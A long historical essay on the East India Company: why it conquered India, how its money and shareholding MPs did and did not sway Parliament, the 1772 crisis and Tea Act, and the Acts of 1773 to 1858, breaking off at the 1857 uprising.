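The oldest explanation is that the Company had a better army. The National Army Museum credits the Company's victories over larger forces to "superior European training and weaponry", and Ingram adds that its officers did not run away. Ingram is otherwise scathing about the army. When Wellesley wanted to invade Mysore at once in 1798, his commander at Madras told him it would take six months to prepare. Part of the problem was that officers made money from contracts for the bullocks that carried the baggage. The officers preferred leisurely sieges that ended in the capture of treasure.

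Drilled infantry explains much of the Company's victory at Buxar, where it was outnumbered more than five to one. It explains less about the Company's victories in 1803, because Indian rulers had by then spent forty years hiring European officers, casting guns and training their own infantry. Kaushik Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, denies that a European "military revolution" conquered India and describes the Company's army as a blend of British and Indian practice. The Company's defeat at Pollilur is also hard to fit into any account in which European training was decisive.

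Finance is a better explanation for the later wars. The Company could lose 4,000 men at Pollilur and return with reinforcements, so its army did not need to be better in every battle. Tirthankar Roy's figures make this the strongest single explanation for the years after about 1780, but it assumes the Company already held Bengal. He also admits that Indian accounts are scarce and hard to read, and some of his comparisons rest on the impressions of British writers at the time. Large errors in any one figure would not change his broad result, because the Company's revenue roughly quadrupled in half a century while its main rivals lost theirs.

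Chance mattered most at the beginning, and it can explain how the Company got Bengal but not how it got the rest of India. If Mir Jafar had changed his mind on the afternoon of the Battle of Plassey, Clive's 3,000 men would have been in serious trouble, and the Company did not yet have the tax revenue to replace them. A defeat in 1757 might have ended like the one in 1690, with a fine and permission to go on trading. After 1765 the Company had enough tax revenue to recover from defeats, as it did after Wadgaon and Pollilur, while Tipu lost his kingdom in two campaigns.

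Indian rulers formed coalitions against the Company in 1764 and again around 1780, but both failed. Critics say the rulers were too short-sighted to unite, but staying out was not obviously a mistake for each of them. Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior*, studied the negotiations before the Mysore war of 1790 and concluded that the rulers who sided with the Company understood the danger it posed. Tipu was also a danger to them, and a closer one. A related paper, *Commitment and Conquest*, argues that the Company's military strength alone could have driven its neighbours to unite against it, but that they found its promises more credible than one another's.

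The Company did not always keep its promises, and it had stopped paying Shah Alam's pension. But by 1790 its allies had some reassurance, because Parliament had banned wars of conquest in 1784. Oak and Swamy treat that law as an important part of the reason Hyderabad and the Marathas sided with the Company against Mysore. If they are right, a law meant to restrain the Company made it seem a safer ally and so helped it defeat Mysore, after which the Marathas became its next major opponents.

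## The Company's influence in Parliament and its rescue in 1773

Only Parliament could change the Company's powers by statute, and in 1783 Burke told its members that Company money had corrupted them. If he was right, the people who were supposed to restrain the Company had reasons not to. Plenty of evidence supports him. The Company bribed its way to a charter in the 1690s, many MPs later owned its stock, and from 1767 the Treasury took a share of the proceeds of Bengal. But Parliament also repeatedly voted against the Company's wishes.

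### The inquiry of 1695

In the 1680s Sir Josiah Child protected the Company's charter by giving the king 10,000 guineas a year. The revolution of 1688–89 drove out his patron, James II, and made Parliament much more powerful, so the Company had more people to win over. A rival syndicate raised £180,000 to influence Parliament, according to Bogart, and the Commons voted to dissolve the Company. But in October 1693, while Parliament was in recess, William III suddenly granted the Company a new 21-year charter.

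In March 1695 a group of MPs examined the Company's accounts. According to Robins, they found that it had spent £107,013 on its "special Service" since the revolution, including £80,468 in 1693. Sir Thomas Cooke, the governor and Child's son-in-law, refused to explain the payments until he had spent some time in the Tower of London and Parliament had passed an Act to protect him from prosecution. He then described a chain of intermediaries. Child had passed £10,000 to the king, as a revival of the old annual gift. The Attorney General had received £545 and the Solicitor General £218. Sir Basil Firebrace had contracts worth £40,000 that paid out only if the Company got its charter. Another £5,500 had reached the Duke of Leeds, President of the King's Privy Council.

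No law banned taking money at court, so the Commons prepared to impeach Leeds for abusing his office. A key witness fled the country, the king ended the session, and the case lapsed. Cooke, Child, Firebrace and Leeds all escaped punishment.

Dalrymple's *The Pillage of an Empire*, an extract from *The Anarchy*, dates the scandal to 1693 and says the Company was paying prominent MPs and ministers £1,200 a year. The inquiry came in 1695, and £1,200 is tiny compared with the sums in the accounts. That figure was probably the Company's ordinary spending in a quieter period. Contemporaries alleged a total of more than £200,000, about twice what the accounts showed.

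Most of the money the inquiry traced went to people around the king, because only the king could grant a charter. In January 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects could trade with the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament forbade it, and it later exposed the payments. In 1698 Parliament gave the trade to the rival syndicate, so the bribes of 1693 gained the Company about five years. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, says the rivals also bribed members of Parliament, as well as voters. Horwitz (2014), in *The East India Trade, The Politicians, and the Constitution*, also finds that the contest spread into the constituencies.

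Party affiliation seems to have mattered at least as much as bribery. Bogart searched MPs' biographies for those who had spoken or acted on the Company's affairs. In the Parliament of 1690–95, Tories made up 59 per cent of the members on the Company's side and 24 per cent of those against it. The Company lost its protection when the Whigs gained the majority after 1695. It arranged its merger with the new company once the Tories had recovered.

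### Members who owned stock

There were no restrictions on who could buy Company stock, which is why contemporaries often described the shareholders' meeting as a popular assembly where the powerful sat beside small investors (Bowen 2009, *People*). An MP could own stock for the dividend, or for the vote and the chance that a friendly director would give his nephew a job in India. Adam Smith wrote that a stockholder acquired "a share, though not in the plunder, yet in the appointment of the plunderers".

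Dalrymple writes in both *The Anarchy* and his essay for Open that nearly a quarter of MPs held Company shares. That figure probably comes from Bowen's studies of the Company's stockholders. People sometimes credit Dalrymple with a figure of about 40 per cent instead, but it isn't reliable enough to use unless someone produces a count to support it.

Members of Parliament who held Company stock did not all want the same thing. The share price rose from £165 in April 1766 to £276 in December 1768, as investors bet on the revenue of Bengal. In May 1769 news arrived of fighting in southern India, and the price fell from £273 to £230 within a month. Members who had bought near the top were furious, and Robins describes them as a powerful group of enemies for the Company. Edmund Burke's kinsman William lost money speculating in the stock with the family's political patron, and the crash endangered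 Edmund's new country estate. Yet Edmund went on defending the Company's charter for several years before he changed his mind.

In a narrower count of MPs with closer ties to the Company, Bogart finds that between four and nine current or former directors sat in the Commons at any time from 1722 to 1747. For later years he uses the lists of Company members in Philips (1940), *The East India Company 1784-1834*, and checks which side they took.

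| Date | Company MPs | Share of the Commons | With the government | With the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1784 | 57 | 10% | 63% | 25% |
| August 1790 | 69 | 12% | 51% | 36% |
| April 1805 | 101 | 15% | 37% | 34% |
| April 1812 | 89 | 14% | 57% | 38% |
| June 1813 | 87 | 13% | 28% | 31% |
| August 1818 | 62 | 9% | 66% | 21% |

In May 1784, about 56 per cent of MPs supported William Pitt the Younger and 39 per cent opposed him, a majority of roughly 95. He would still have had a majority of more than twenty if all of his 36 or so Company supporters had changed sides. Bogart, however, thinks a group this size could seriously hurt a government by withdrawing its support.

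They were also unlikely to act together. Carson (2012), in *The East India Company, Britain and India 1770–1790*, counts about 45 "nabobs", men who had returned rich from India, in the Commons between 1784 and 1790. She says they never acted as a combined interest group, which limited their effect on Indian legislation. Even the directors could split. The Spectator reported in January 1831 that in a vote on the Civil List, which paid for the royal household, one director had supported an amendment, seven had opposed it and three had stayed away. The vote did not concern India, so it shows only that directors had ordinary party loyalties. They had more reason to agree on the monopoly. The same article valued the Company votes held by all the directors and proprietors in Parliament at £220,000.

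### The bargain of 1767

The government had a larger financial interest in the Company than any member of Parliament did. The Seven Years' War had left Britain victorious but nearly bankrupt in 1763. Two years later the Company took over Bengal's revenue, and William Pitt the Elder, as prime minister, wanted a share of it for the government.

He could have asked Parliament to declare that Bengal belonged to the Crown. But the Company held its right to the revenue by a grant from the Mughal emperor, not technically by conquest, and many MPs were nervous about seizing a chartered corporation's property. They also feared that whoever controlled appointments in India could use them to buy control of British politics. The Crown would also have had to govern any territory it took.

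In November 1766 the directors offered the state the whole territorial revenue after expenses, in return for a 37-year extension of the charter and a guaranteed dividend of 15 per cent. The shareholders thought this too generous. In May 1767 they met from noon until four the next morning and voted to raise their dividend from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Parliament responded in June with an Act that held the dividend at 10 per cent, and the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. The two sides renewed the arrangement in 1769, when the Company won permission to raise its dividend gradually to 12.5 per cent.

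The Company's payment to the Treasury came to about a quarter of the annual surplus that Clive had forecast from Bengal. The state collected it without governing Bengal or settling who owned the province. A minister who wanted the Company to lower taxes in Bengal would now have risked the Treasury's income as well as the shareholders'. *From Ledger to Budget*, a study of British finance in India, dates the deep involvement of MPs and prime ministers in the Company's finances from this point.

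Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* says that the Company had not managed to pay since 1768. Bogart says it paid for several years, which is more plausible because in 1769 it agreed to keep paying in return for a higher dividend.

The £400,000 came on top of customs duties. By Bogart's figures, duties on the Company's trade brought in £833,814 around 1770, or about 7.5 per cent of all government revenue, so the state would have hurt its own finances by letting the Company fail.

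### The crash of 1772

The Company's revenue from Bengal fell short of expectations almost at once while its costs kept rising, so its council in Calcutta set up an emergency fund in October 1769. Famine struck the province the following year. The Company's military and commercial spending there reached £3.2 million in 1770–71, one and a half times its revenue.

The council covered the gap by borrowing from the Company's own officials, many of whom had made fortunes in Bengal and wanted to send them home. An official paid rupees into the Calcutta treasury and received a bill of exchange, a written order for the Company to pay him in London. The directors had set limits on these bills, but their officials far exceeded them. In July 1771, with bills pouring in, the directors accepted them because a refusal might have ruined the Company's credit. As a result, the bills they were liable to pay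 rose from £296,562 in 1770–71 to £1,577,959 in 1771–72, according to Bowen's *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (2009).

The shareholders kept raising their dividend, voting for 11 per cent in December 1769, 12 per cent in September 1770 and 12.5 per cent in March 1771. They took the full 12.5 per cent again a year later. Meanwhile, an American boycott had left 18 million pounds of tea in the Company's London warehouses.

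On 8 June 1772 a London banker called Alexander Fordyce disappeared, leaving debts of £550,000. He had bet that Company stock would fall, but it had risen. He owed much of the money to a Scottish bank, which collapsed, and about thirty more banks failed in less than three weeks. With ready money scarce, the Company postponed its September sale, which would have brought in cash. It then owed more than £1.5 million on its bills, nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes and £300,000 to the Bank of England. In July it asked the Bank for another £400,000, and two weeks later for £300,000 more, but the Bank could provide only £200,000 of the second request. In August the directors secretly told the government that they needed at least £1 million. The news leaked on 18 September, and the shares fell by 10 per cent.

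Robins's dates show that the banks failed in June, before the Company's debts became public. This rules out Dalrymple's order of events, in which the banks fell "like dominoes" after the debts were known. The Company was still partly to blame for the panic, because speculators had bought its shares on credit and the fall in the share price in 1769 had ruined many of them.

### The loan and the Tea Act

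The Company's monopoly ran until 1780, so ministers in 1772 could not pressure it by refusing to renew the monopoly. They gained leverage when the Company faced bankruptcy and needed financial help, which they could withhold.

The directors asked for £1.5 million and the right to resume dividends once the Company had repaid half. Parliament lent £1.4 million and capped the dividend at 6 per cent until the Company had repaid all of it. It also made the help conditional on "proper Regulation" of the Company's affairs, which it enacted in the Regulating Act of 1773. Directors who wanted to reform the Company themselves had planned to send a commission of supervisors to India, but Parliament stopped it from sailing. The Company protested that this destroyed its charter and would endanger the City of London's independence, an argument that might have succeeded if the Company had been solvent.

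Ministers could dictate the terms of the loan, but they could hardly refuse to lend when so much tax was outstanding and the banks had barely recovered. Lord North, the prime minister, told the Commons that the Crown would govern the territory better than "Directors incapable of governing it", but he avoided taking on that responsibility and left the Company in charge. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* says the loan was given in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority, while Robins says North chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal.

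The government lost its leverage over the Company once the debt was cleared. The Company repaid the loan by 1776 or 1777 and raised its dividend to 8 per cent. In the summer of 1776 the directors voted to recall Warren Hastings from Bengal, but the shareholders overruled them, and did so again in 1782. George III wanted Hastings dismissed, but the Regulating Act had not given ministers the power to recall him.

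The rescue also included a plan to sell the Company's unsold tea. Until then the Company had sold its tea at auction in London to merchants, who shipped some of it to America. In 1760 Americans drank over a million pounds of tea, most of it smuggled to avoid British taxes. In 1767 Parliament imposed a duty on tea entering the colonies, and many colonists stopped buying it. Legal imports fell from 869,000 pounds in 1768 to 108,000 in 1770.

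The Tea Act of 1773 let the Company ship tea to America itself, without middlemen, and removed the duty it paid on bringing that tea into Britain. This would make legal tea cheaper than smuggled tea, so ministers expected the colonists to accept the remaining American duty. A few MPs warned that they would not. The boycott had been fading, but the Act revived it and turned it against the Company as well as the duty. American merchants stood to lose business to the Company's monopoly, and pamphleteers reminded readers what the Company had done in Bengal. One, signing himself "Rusticus", wrote that it had "sacrificed Millions for the Sake of Gain".

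The Company planned to send 2,000 chests of tea to four ports. Its agents in New York and Philadelphia resigned after being threatened. At Boston, on 16 December 1773, men dressed as Mohawks threw 90,000 pounds of tea, worth £9,659, into the harbour. The British closed the port until the townspeople paid for the tea, which they never did, and fighting broke out at Lexington in April 1775. The colonists had been quarrelling with Parliament over taxation for a decade, so the Tea Act was only the immediate cause of the crisis.

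The Tea Act was partly a favour from a friendly legislature, but North kept the American duty on tea, which the Company had lobbied hard against. He was trying to use the same tea to rescue the Company and to defend Parliament's right to tax the colonies.

### How Fox's bill fell

War in India was draining the Company's treasury, and in March 1783 the directors petitioned Parliament for relief. Fox and North, old enemies who had formed a government together, tried to use this weakness to pass a bill replacing the directors with commissioners named by Parliament. The share price fell by about 13 per cent on the news, so investors evidently thought the bill would pass.

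The Company fought Fox's bill with a public campaign about chartered rights and Fox's patronage. On 5 December the caricaturist James Sayers published *Carlo Khan's Triumphal Entry into Leadenhall Street*. It showed Fox as a Mughal emperor riding to the Company's headquarters on an elephant with North's face, while Burke walked in front with a trumpet. North later complained that "the idle nonsense about Carlo Khan" had misled people, and Pitt rewarded Sayers with an official post. The shareholders passed a vote of thanks to towns that had petitioned the king or instructed their MPs against the bill.

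The Commons passed Fox's India Bill by large majorities despite the Company's campaign against it. George III, who hated Fox, then turned the Lords against the bill, dismissed the government and made Pitt prime minister. The campaign had made this easier by turning opinion against Fox. But the Company could not defeat the bill in the elected house, where its money was supposed to give it influence, and needed a king who had his own reasons for wanting the ministers gone. Fox's party lost heavily in the election of 1784 and blamed bribery by the nabobs. Some of that was probably true, though losing parties often make such claims.

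The Company was insolvent when Pitt became prime minister. In June 1784 its chairman, Nathaniel Smith, told the Commons that he would not answer for the consequences if he had to announce that there was no dividend, because the news would soon reach Holland, where many investors lived. Pitt let the Company borrow to pay its shareholders 8 per cent. Ministers had used the Company's insolvency in 1773 to make it accept regulation, but in 1784 the chairman used it to protect the dividend, even as Pitt prepared to put the directors under a board of ministers.

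### What the money bought

The Company did not capture Parliament, if capture means that Parliament did what the Company wanted. Parliament gave the Company's trade to a rival in 1698, and in 1700 it banned the sale in Britain of many of the Asian textiles the Company imported. It capped the Company's dividend in 1767 and regulated the Company in 1773 and again in 1784. The directors bitterly opposed some of these measures but failed to stop them.

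Money helped individuals in Parliament much more than it helped the Company. On 21 May 1773 the Commons sat through the night to debate a motion that Clive, who was an MP, had illegally taken public property in Bengal for himself. Clive's friends amended the motion until it was harmless. The House then declared that he had rendered "great and meritorious service", and he kept his fortune. Within weeks the same House passed the Regulating Act despite the Company's protests.

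The most suspicious case came after Pitt's victory. Company servants at Madras claimed to have lent huge sums to the Nawab of Arcot, the ruler of the surrounding country, and had arranged the invasion of neighbouring Tanjore to secure repayment. Fox's bill would have cancelled such debts. Pitt's Act of 1784 provided for paying those "justly due", and his government set aside £480,000 a year to pay them, although no tribunal had examined the claims. Burke accused ministers of "collusion" with the creditors, and Philip Francis doubted that anyone had ever lent the Nawab a shilling of real English money. By 1804 the creditors had received £3.7 million. Others then made further claims, which eventually reached £30.4 million. This time the government appointed commissioners to examine them, and by the time they finished in 1830 they had accepted £2.7 million, about 9 per cent.

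## What each Act of Parliament changed, 1773 to 1858

Parliament passed seven main Acts on the Company's government of India between 1773 and 1858. They gave ministers more and more power over the Company, and its civil officials became less corrupt after the 1780s. But the Company took most of its territory, sometimes with ministers' permission, after Parliament condemned conquest in 1784.

### 1773: a governor-general without a majority

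By 1773 the Company was close to bankruptcy while its officials were coming home rich. According to Ilbert, a Commons committee found that princes and others in Bengal had paid out almost £6 million between 1757 and 1766. Parliament complained in the preamble to the Regulating Act (reprinted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *India*) of "various abuses" that had injured the public credit and the Company's trade. A copy of the bill on the Milestone Documents site, with its amendments marked, also includes the words "Oppressions" and "Scandal and Dishonour of this Nation". The Act omits these words, so its preamble mentions no injury to Indians.

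Parliament relied mainly on choosing the right people and paying them well. It appointed Warren Hastings as governor-general and four councillors for five years, paying Hastings £25,000 a year and each councillor £10,000, and forbade them to trade for themselves. Nobody in the Company's service could take presents from Indian rulers. Madras and Bombay needed Bengal's consent to start a war, except in an emergency or on special orders from London. The directors had to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue and government, but ministers had no power to change the replies.

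The council failed because of its voting rule. The majority's decision bound the governor-general, who had an extra vote only to break a tie. One councillor, Richard Barwell, was an experienced Company man and usually sided with Hastings. The other three, General Clavering, Colonel Monson and Philip Francis, arrived from England in October 1774, already suspicious of the government they were joining. They outvoted Hastings for two years. He remained the head of a government whose policy he opposed, and only people in London could settle the quarrel.

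In March 1775 the majority took up a charge by Nandakumar, a Bengali official, that Hastings had taken bribes. Soon afterwards the new Supreme Court at Calcutta tried Nandakumar for an old forgery and sentenced him to death under an English statute of 1728. A century later, lawyers still disagreed about whether the statute had applied in Calcutta. Historians disagree about whether Hastings was involved in the prosecution, but any Indian thinking of accusing a governor-general almost certainly saw the sentence as a warning.

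Monson's death in September 1776 broke the deadlock by leaving the council split two against two, which gave Hastings the casting vote. (Ilbert attributes this to Clavering's death, but Clavering lived until August 1777.) Meanwhile, Hastings's agents in London had offered his resignation, as he had authorised them to do at his lowest point, and the directors had accepted it. When the news reached Calcutta, Hastings disowned the resignation and Clavering tried to take over the government. For a few days both men claimed to be governor-general, until the judges ruled that Hastings had not resigned.

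The judges also quarrelled with the council. Parliament had set up their court to hear complaints of oppression by the Company's servants, without settling which law it should apply or whether it could overrule the council. When the court's officers tried to serve a writ on a landholder at Cossijurah, the council sent sepoys to drive them off. In 1781 Parliament largely took the council's side and removed the collection of revenue from the court's jurisdiction. Most people in Bengal dealt with the Company mainly as a tax collector, so the court was now much less use to them. Ilbert doubts that the court was a safe way to protect them anyway, since English law in such a different country could be "an instrument of the most monstrous injustice".

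Bengal's new authority over the other presidencies worked no better. In March 1775 the Bombay government made a treaty with a claimant to the Maratha leadership and went to war for him without asking the council in Calcutta. The council cancelled the treaty, but the directors then approved the treaty itself. Bombay was still backing the same man when its army surrendered at Wadgaon in 1779.

### 1784: the Board of Control

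Under the Regulating Act, ministers could already read the Company's letters. Pitt's India Act also let them rewrite its replies. It created a Board of Control of six privy councillors, including the Chancellor of the Exchequer and a secretary of state. The Board had power to "superintend, direct, and control" the civil and military government of India and its revenues, while the directors continued to run the Company's trade.

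The directors' staff drafted each letter to India, and the directors now sent the draft to the Board, which could see any related papers. The Board could approve the draft, strike out paragraphs or add new ones, and the directors then had to send the result as their own. If they delayed, the Board could have its own orders sent without their agreement. On secret matters, chiefly war and diplomacy, the Board sent orders through a committee of no more than three directors, who did not tell the rest.

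The Crown could now recall any of the Company's officials in India. The shareholders, who had twice kept Hastings in office, could no longer reverse a decision of the directors that the Board had approved. But the directors still chose whom to send to India, and this patronage was the main reason people wanted to be directors. Pitt had learned from Fox's defeat that Parliament would not let ministers control it.

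In practice Henry Dundas, Pitt's closest ally, ran the Board almost from the start, and he was its president from 1793 to 1801. He also had considerable influence over who became a director. Philips explains that six directors retired each year and came back the next, because the sitting directors issued a list of recommended candidates and the shareholders nearly always elected them. Only three candidates tried to beat the list between 1784 and 1834, and all three failed. A newcomer therefore had to wait for a director to die or sell his stock, and often began canvassing four or five years ahead.

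Dundas's support could shorten a candidate's wait for election as a director. In 1794 he secured Charles Grant's election after a two-month canvass, the shortest on record. Sweny Toone, a retired Bengal officer, stood in 1798 with the backing of Dundas, the Treasury and 21 directors, but still found canvassing so exhausting that he wrote "a campaign is nothing to a canvass". Some directors therefore owed their seats to the minister who supervised them, although they were supposed to be independent of ministers.

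When ministers and the Company's directors disagreed openly, ministers usually got their way. In 1788 the Board ordered four royal regiments to India and charged the Company for them. The directors objected that under an Act of 1781 they had to pay only for troops they had asked for. Pitt passed another Act declaring that the Board had been right, though he accepted a limit on the number of soldiers whose cost it could charge to India.

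Parliament responded to the divided council by weakening it. Pitt's Act reduced it to three members besides the governor-general. Lord Cornwallis then refused to become governor-general unless he could override the council, and in 1786 Parliament allowed this in special cases, on his own responsibility. After that, the people best able to restrain a governor-general were in London, several months away by sea.

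Officials' conduct improved under Cornwallis, who raised their pay, stopped revenue officers from trading on their own account and enforced his rules. He also shut Indians out of the senior posts, which he blamed them for corrupting. Decent salaries and a governor-general who could give orders probably did more to improve conduct than the harsher penalties in Pitt's Act, which had little to do with it. After two years, Parliament repealed the clause that made returning officials declare their fortunes on oath. The special court of judges, peers and MPs that the Act created to try offences committed in India apparently never sat.

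### The trial of Warren Hastings

Parliament also tried to hold Hastings personally responsible for what the Company had done. He came home in 1785, Burke brought charges the following year, and the Commons voted in 1787 to impeach him. Impeachment, in which the Commons prosecutes and the Lords judge, let Parliament try a governor for abusing his power even if he had broken no ordinary criminal law. The trial opened in Westminster Hall in February 1788.

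The most important charges concerned money that Hastings had raised for the Company's wars. He had demanded extra payments from Chait Singh, the raja of Benares, and in 1781 went there to fine him about £500,000 for resisting. When Hastings arrested the raja, the raja's followers killed the guards and revolted, and Hastings deposed him. Hastings then pressed the ruler of Awadh to pay his debts to the Company by seizing treasure from his own mother and grandmother, the Begums. Other charges accused Hastings of taking presents and awarding corrupt contracts. He replied that the Company had been fighting for its survival, that an Indian ruler in his position could have made the same demands, and that most of the money had gone to the Company.

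The prosecution had to prove all this in London, years later, under ordinary English rules of evidence. The Lords also made it present its whole case before the defence began. They sat for fewer than 150 days in seven years, because they had other business and Parliament met for only part of the year. Burke and his colleagues dropped most of the charges to save time. By then Britain was at war with revolutionary France and the public had lost interest. Cornwallis, home from India with a high reputation, gave evidence for the defence. In April 1795 only 29 peers voted, and they acquitted Hastings on every charge by large majorities.

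Hastings had spent about £70,000 on his defence, so a later governor-general had some reason to fear a trial even if he expected to win. But his acquittal after seven years showed how hard it was to convict anyone, particularly of raising money for the Company by force. Parliament never impeached another governor-general. When the Company called Hastings as a witness in 1813, members of the Commons stood as he came in.

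### 1793: the duty to obey

Warren Hastings was still on trial when the Company's privileges next came up for renewal. Pitt was at the height of his power and war with France had just begun, so few MPs wanted an argument about India. The *East India Company Act 1793* extended the monopoly for twenty years from March 1794, after which Parliament could end it on three years' notice. The Act also moved the cost of the Board of Control's salaries to Indian revenues.

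The Act made it a crime for a governor-general, or anyone else in the Company's service in India, to disobey the directors' orders wilfully. Anyone who pleaded necessity had to prove it, but London relied on the governor-general's own letters to learn what had happened, so he was well placed to show that he had been forced to act. No governor-general ever stood trial under the clause.

### Who authorised the conquests

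In Pitt's Act, Parliament called "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion" in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", and it repeated the words in 1793. Parliament gave this only as the reason for a rule about permission, although people often take it as a ban on conquest. The governor-general needed express authority from the directors or their secret committee to start a war with an Indian state, make a treaty that committed him to one, or guarantee a ruler's territory. He could fight without permission if an Indian state had attacked the British or was actually preparing to, or if it threatened a ruler whom the British already protected by treaty.

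Ministers could therefore permit a conquest through the secret committee without most of the directors knowing. The exception for protected rulers also widened as the Company made more alliances, because each ally gave it another border to defend.

The rule still had some effect. In 1789 Cornwallis wanted Hyderabad's help against Tipu Sultan of Mysore but thought the Act prevented him from making a new treaty, so he wrote the ruler of Hyderabad a letter that he said was as binding as a treaty. It promised troops that the ruler could use against anyone except the Company's allies, and Tipu was not on the list of allies. The next governor-general, Sir John Shore, was more scrupulous. In 1795, partly because of the Act, he kept the Company out of a war in which the Marathas defeated Hyderabad. Critics at the time thought he had betrayed a friend.

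Richard Wellesley, who took over in 1798, had no such scruples. He had served on the Board of Control and was on good terms with Pitt and Dundas. In June 1798 he read a proclamation by the French governor of Mauritius, who was asking for volunteers to help Tipu drive out the British. Only about a hundred men went, but Wellesley ordered his army to prepare for war anyway. Ministers had seen the same proclamation, and that same month the secret committee wrote that he need not wait for Tipu to attack if he thought Tipu was hostile. The letter took months to arrive, so Wellesley had acted before he knew that London agreed.

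A hundred French volunteers were a weak reason to destroy Tipu's kingdom, but Bonaparte had landed in Egypt in July 1798, and nobody in London was inclined to object. After the Company's army killed Tipu in 1799, the king made Wellesley a marquess and the Company gave him £5,000 a year. Both Houses of Parliament thanked him, even though the war arguably broke the spirit of their 1784 declaration against conquest.

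Wellesley's war with the Marathas began without London's authorisation. Sindhia and the ruler of Nagpur saw Wellesley's treaty with the Peshwa as a threat to their independence. In August 1803 Wellesley's brother Arthur, using powers Wellesley had given him, declared war on them. In March 1804 Lord Castlereagh, president of the Board of Control, wrote that the treaty was likely to entangle the Company in the Marathas' quarrels. By then Sindhia had been beaten and had given up Delhi.

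The directors had wanted to be rid of Wellesley for some time because he had fought expensive wars, founded a college in Calcutta without asking them, and given his brother Henry a post in Awadh that should have gone to a Company servant. He had offered to resign in 1802, but ministers valued him and helped persuade him to stay. The ministers changed their minds when another Maratha chief, Holkar, routed a British column in 1804 and it became clear that the expensive war was not over. Ministers and directors agreed to send Cornwallis, who was 66 and in poor health, to replace him and make peace. Historians usually call this a recall, although Wellesley had already asked to leave.

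Cornwallis reached Calcutta in July 1805 and died in October. His successor, Sir George Barlow, made peace, returned some land to Sindhia and withdrew the Company's protection from several smaller states. The Company kept Delhi, Agra and the coast of Orissa. The directors drafted a letter condemning Wellesley's government, but the Board of Control refused to let them send it. In 1808 the Commons rejected charges against Wellesley over his treatment of Awadh and voted its approval of his conduct, and a year later he was foreign secretary.

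Ministers' part in the Company's other conquests varied just as much.

| War or annexation | Who decided on it | What London did |
|---|---|---|
| Mysore, 1790–92 | Cornwallis, after Tipu attacked a protected ally | Approved; the Company and its allies took half of Tipu's land |
| Mysore, 1799 | Wellesley, with the secret committee's agreement | Rewarded him |
| Marathas, 1803–05 | Wellesley, without permission | Replaced him but kept most of the land |
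| Marathas, 1817–18 | Lord Hastings, whom ministers had allowed to fight bands of raiders | Kept the Peshwa's lands |
| Sindh, 1843 | Lord Ellenborough and his general, Charles Napier | Ministers had doubts but kept it |
| Punjab, 1849 | Lord Dalhousie, after a Sikh revolt | Approved afterwards |
| Awadh, 1856 | Dalhousie, with permission from the directors and the Board | Had approved beforehand |

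The Sindh case is evidence against the view that ministers restrained a greedy Company. In 1844 the directors used their power of recall to dismiss Ellenborough, whom they thought reckless, even though the government wanted to keep him. Sir John Hobhouse, who had been president of the Board when Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1838, later told a Commons committee that he had made that war himself, without the directors' knowledge. The 1784 clause did not cover Afghanistan, but India paid for most of the war.

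Distance explains how some of these wars began, particularly in 1803, but not why Britain kept the land. Ministers had months or years to decide whether to hand it back, and the power to order its return. Barlow's concessions in 1805 show that they could give up territory when it was expensive to defend, but they seldom did. They disliked wars that cost too much or went badly, and removed Wellesley for that reason. Otherwise they wanted the conquests or were content to have them.

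### 1813 and 1833: the end of trade

Wellesley's wars had left the Company so deep in debt that in 1808 it had to ask Parliament for relief. A Commons committee investigated its affairs for the next four years. Meanwhile, British merchants wanted new markets because Napoleon had closed the ports of Europe to them. The Company argued that it could not afford to govern India without the profits of its monopoly. But its accounts mixed trade with tax revenue so thoroughly that nobody could tell whether the trade made a profit, except on tea. Parliament let it keep the tea trade and its monopoly in China, opened the rest of the trade with India, and made it keep separate accounts for trade and tax revenue.

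The Company also argued that a crowd of private Englishmen would mistreat Indians. Its witnesses had a point, since an Indian assaulted by an Englishman might have to travel hundreds of miles to the nearest court that could try his attacker. Parliament responded by giving local magistrates power over assaults and small debts, and by making traders and missionaries apply for licences. If the directors refused one, the Board of Control could grant it. The Act also set aside 100,000 rupees a year for Indian learning and science, though the Company's government spent very little of it for the next ten years.

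Ending the Company's monopoly in 1813 changed who could trade with India but had no obvious effect on how the Company governed. It went to war with Nepal in 1814 and with the Marathas in 1817.

By 1833 Parliament had just reformed its own elections and wanted to make other reforms. It ended the Company's remaining trade and told it to sell its commercial property. This answered an old complaint that a merchant should not also be a ruler, but it left the shareholders owning a business whose only activity was governing India. Parliament also fixed their dividend, so they no longer gained or lost money according to how well the Company governed.

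In the 1833 Act, Parliament gave the governor-general and his council the power to make laws for all the Company's territories, which had until then had several different sets of laws. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay joined the council to help write the new laws. Parliament also declared that no Indian should be barred from the Company's service "by reason only of his religion, place of birth, descent, colour". It told the governor-general to prepare laws to improve the condition of slaves and to end slavery as soon as it was safe.

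These promises took a long time to affect anyone. The directors continued to appoint the Company's senior civil servants, and they appointed no Indians. The first Indian to enter that service, Satyendranath Tagore, passed the examination in London in 1863, thirty years after the Act and five years after the end of Company rule. A law of 1843 stopped courts in India from enforcing claims to own slaves. Macaulay's commission drafted a criminal code in the 1830s, but it did not become law until 1860.

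### 1853: the last renewal

By 1853 the strongest objection to the Company was that its directors still gave jobs in India to their relations and friends. *An Act to provide for the Government of India*, passed that August, took this patronage away, and the Board of Control replaced it with a competitive examination. Candidates no longer needed to know a director, but they did need an English education and a way to get to London.

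The Act also cut the number of directors from 24 to 18 and let the Crown appoint three of them, rising to six as seats fell vacant. The Crown's directors needed at least ten years' service in India, and the shareholders could not remove them. Every new director swore to govern India "in trust for the Crown". Shareholders' meetings had to be adjourned if fewer than twenty voters attended.

Parliament also enlarged the governor-general's council to twelve members when it met to make laws, and opened those meetings to the public. The members included two judges and a representative from each of the main provinces. All twelve were British, so there was no Indian member who might have warned the others how people would react to their decisions over the next four years.

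### The uprising of 1857

The revolt that ended the Company's rule began in its Bengal army. Many of that army's sepoys were high-caste Hindus from Awadh and the country around it, and by 1857 they had several grievances. After annexing Sindh and the Punjab, the Company no longer counted them as foreign and stopped paying sepoys extra for serving there. From 1856 new recruits had to agree to serve overseas, although many Hindus believed that they would lose their caste by crossing the sea. In the same year Dalhousie annexed Awadh, where many sepoys had families and land.

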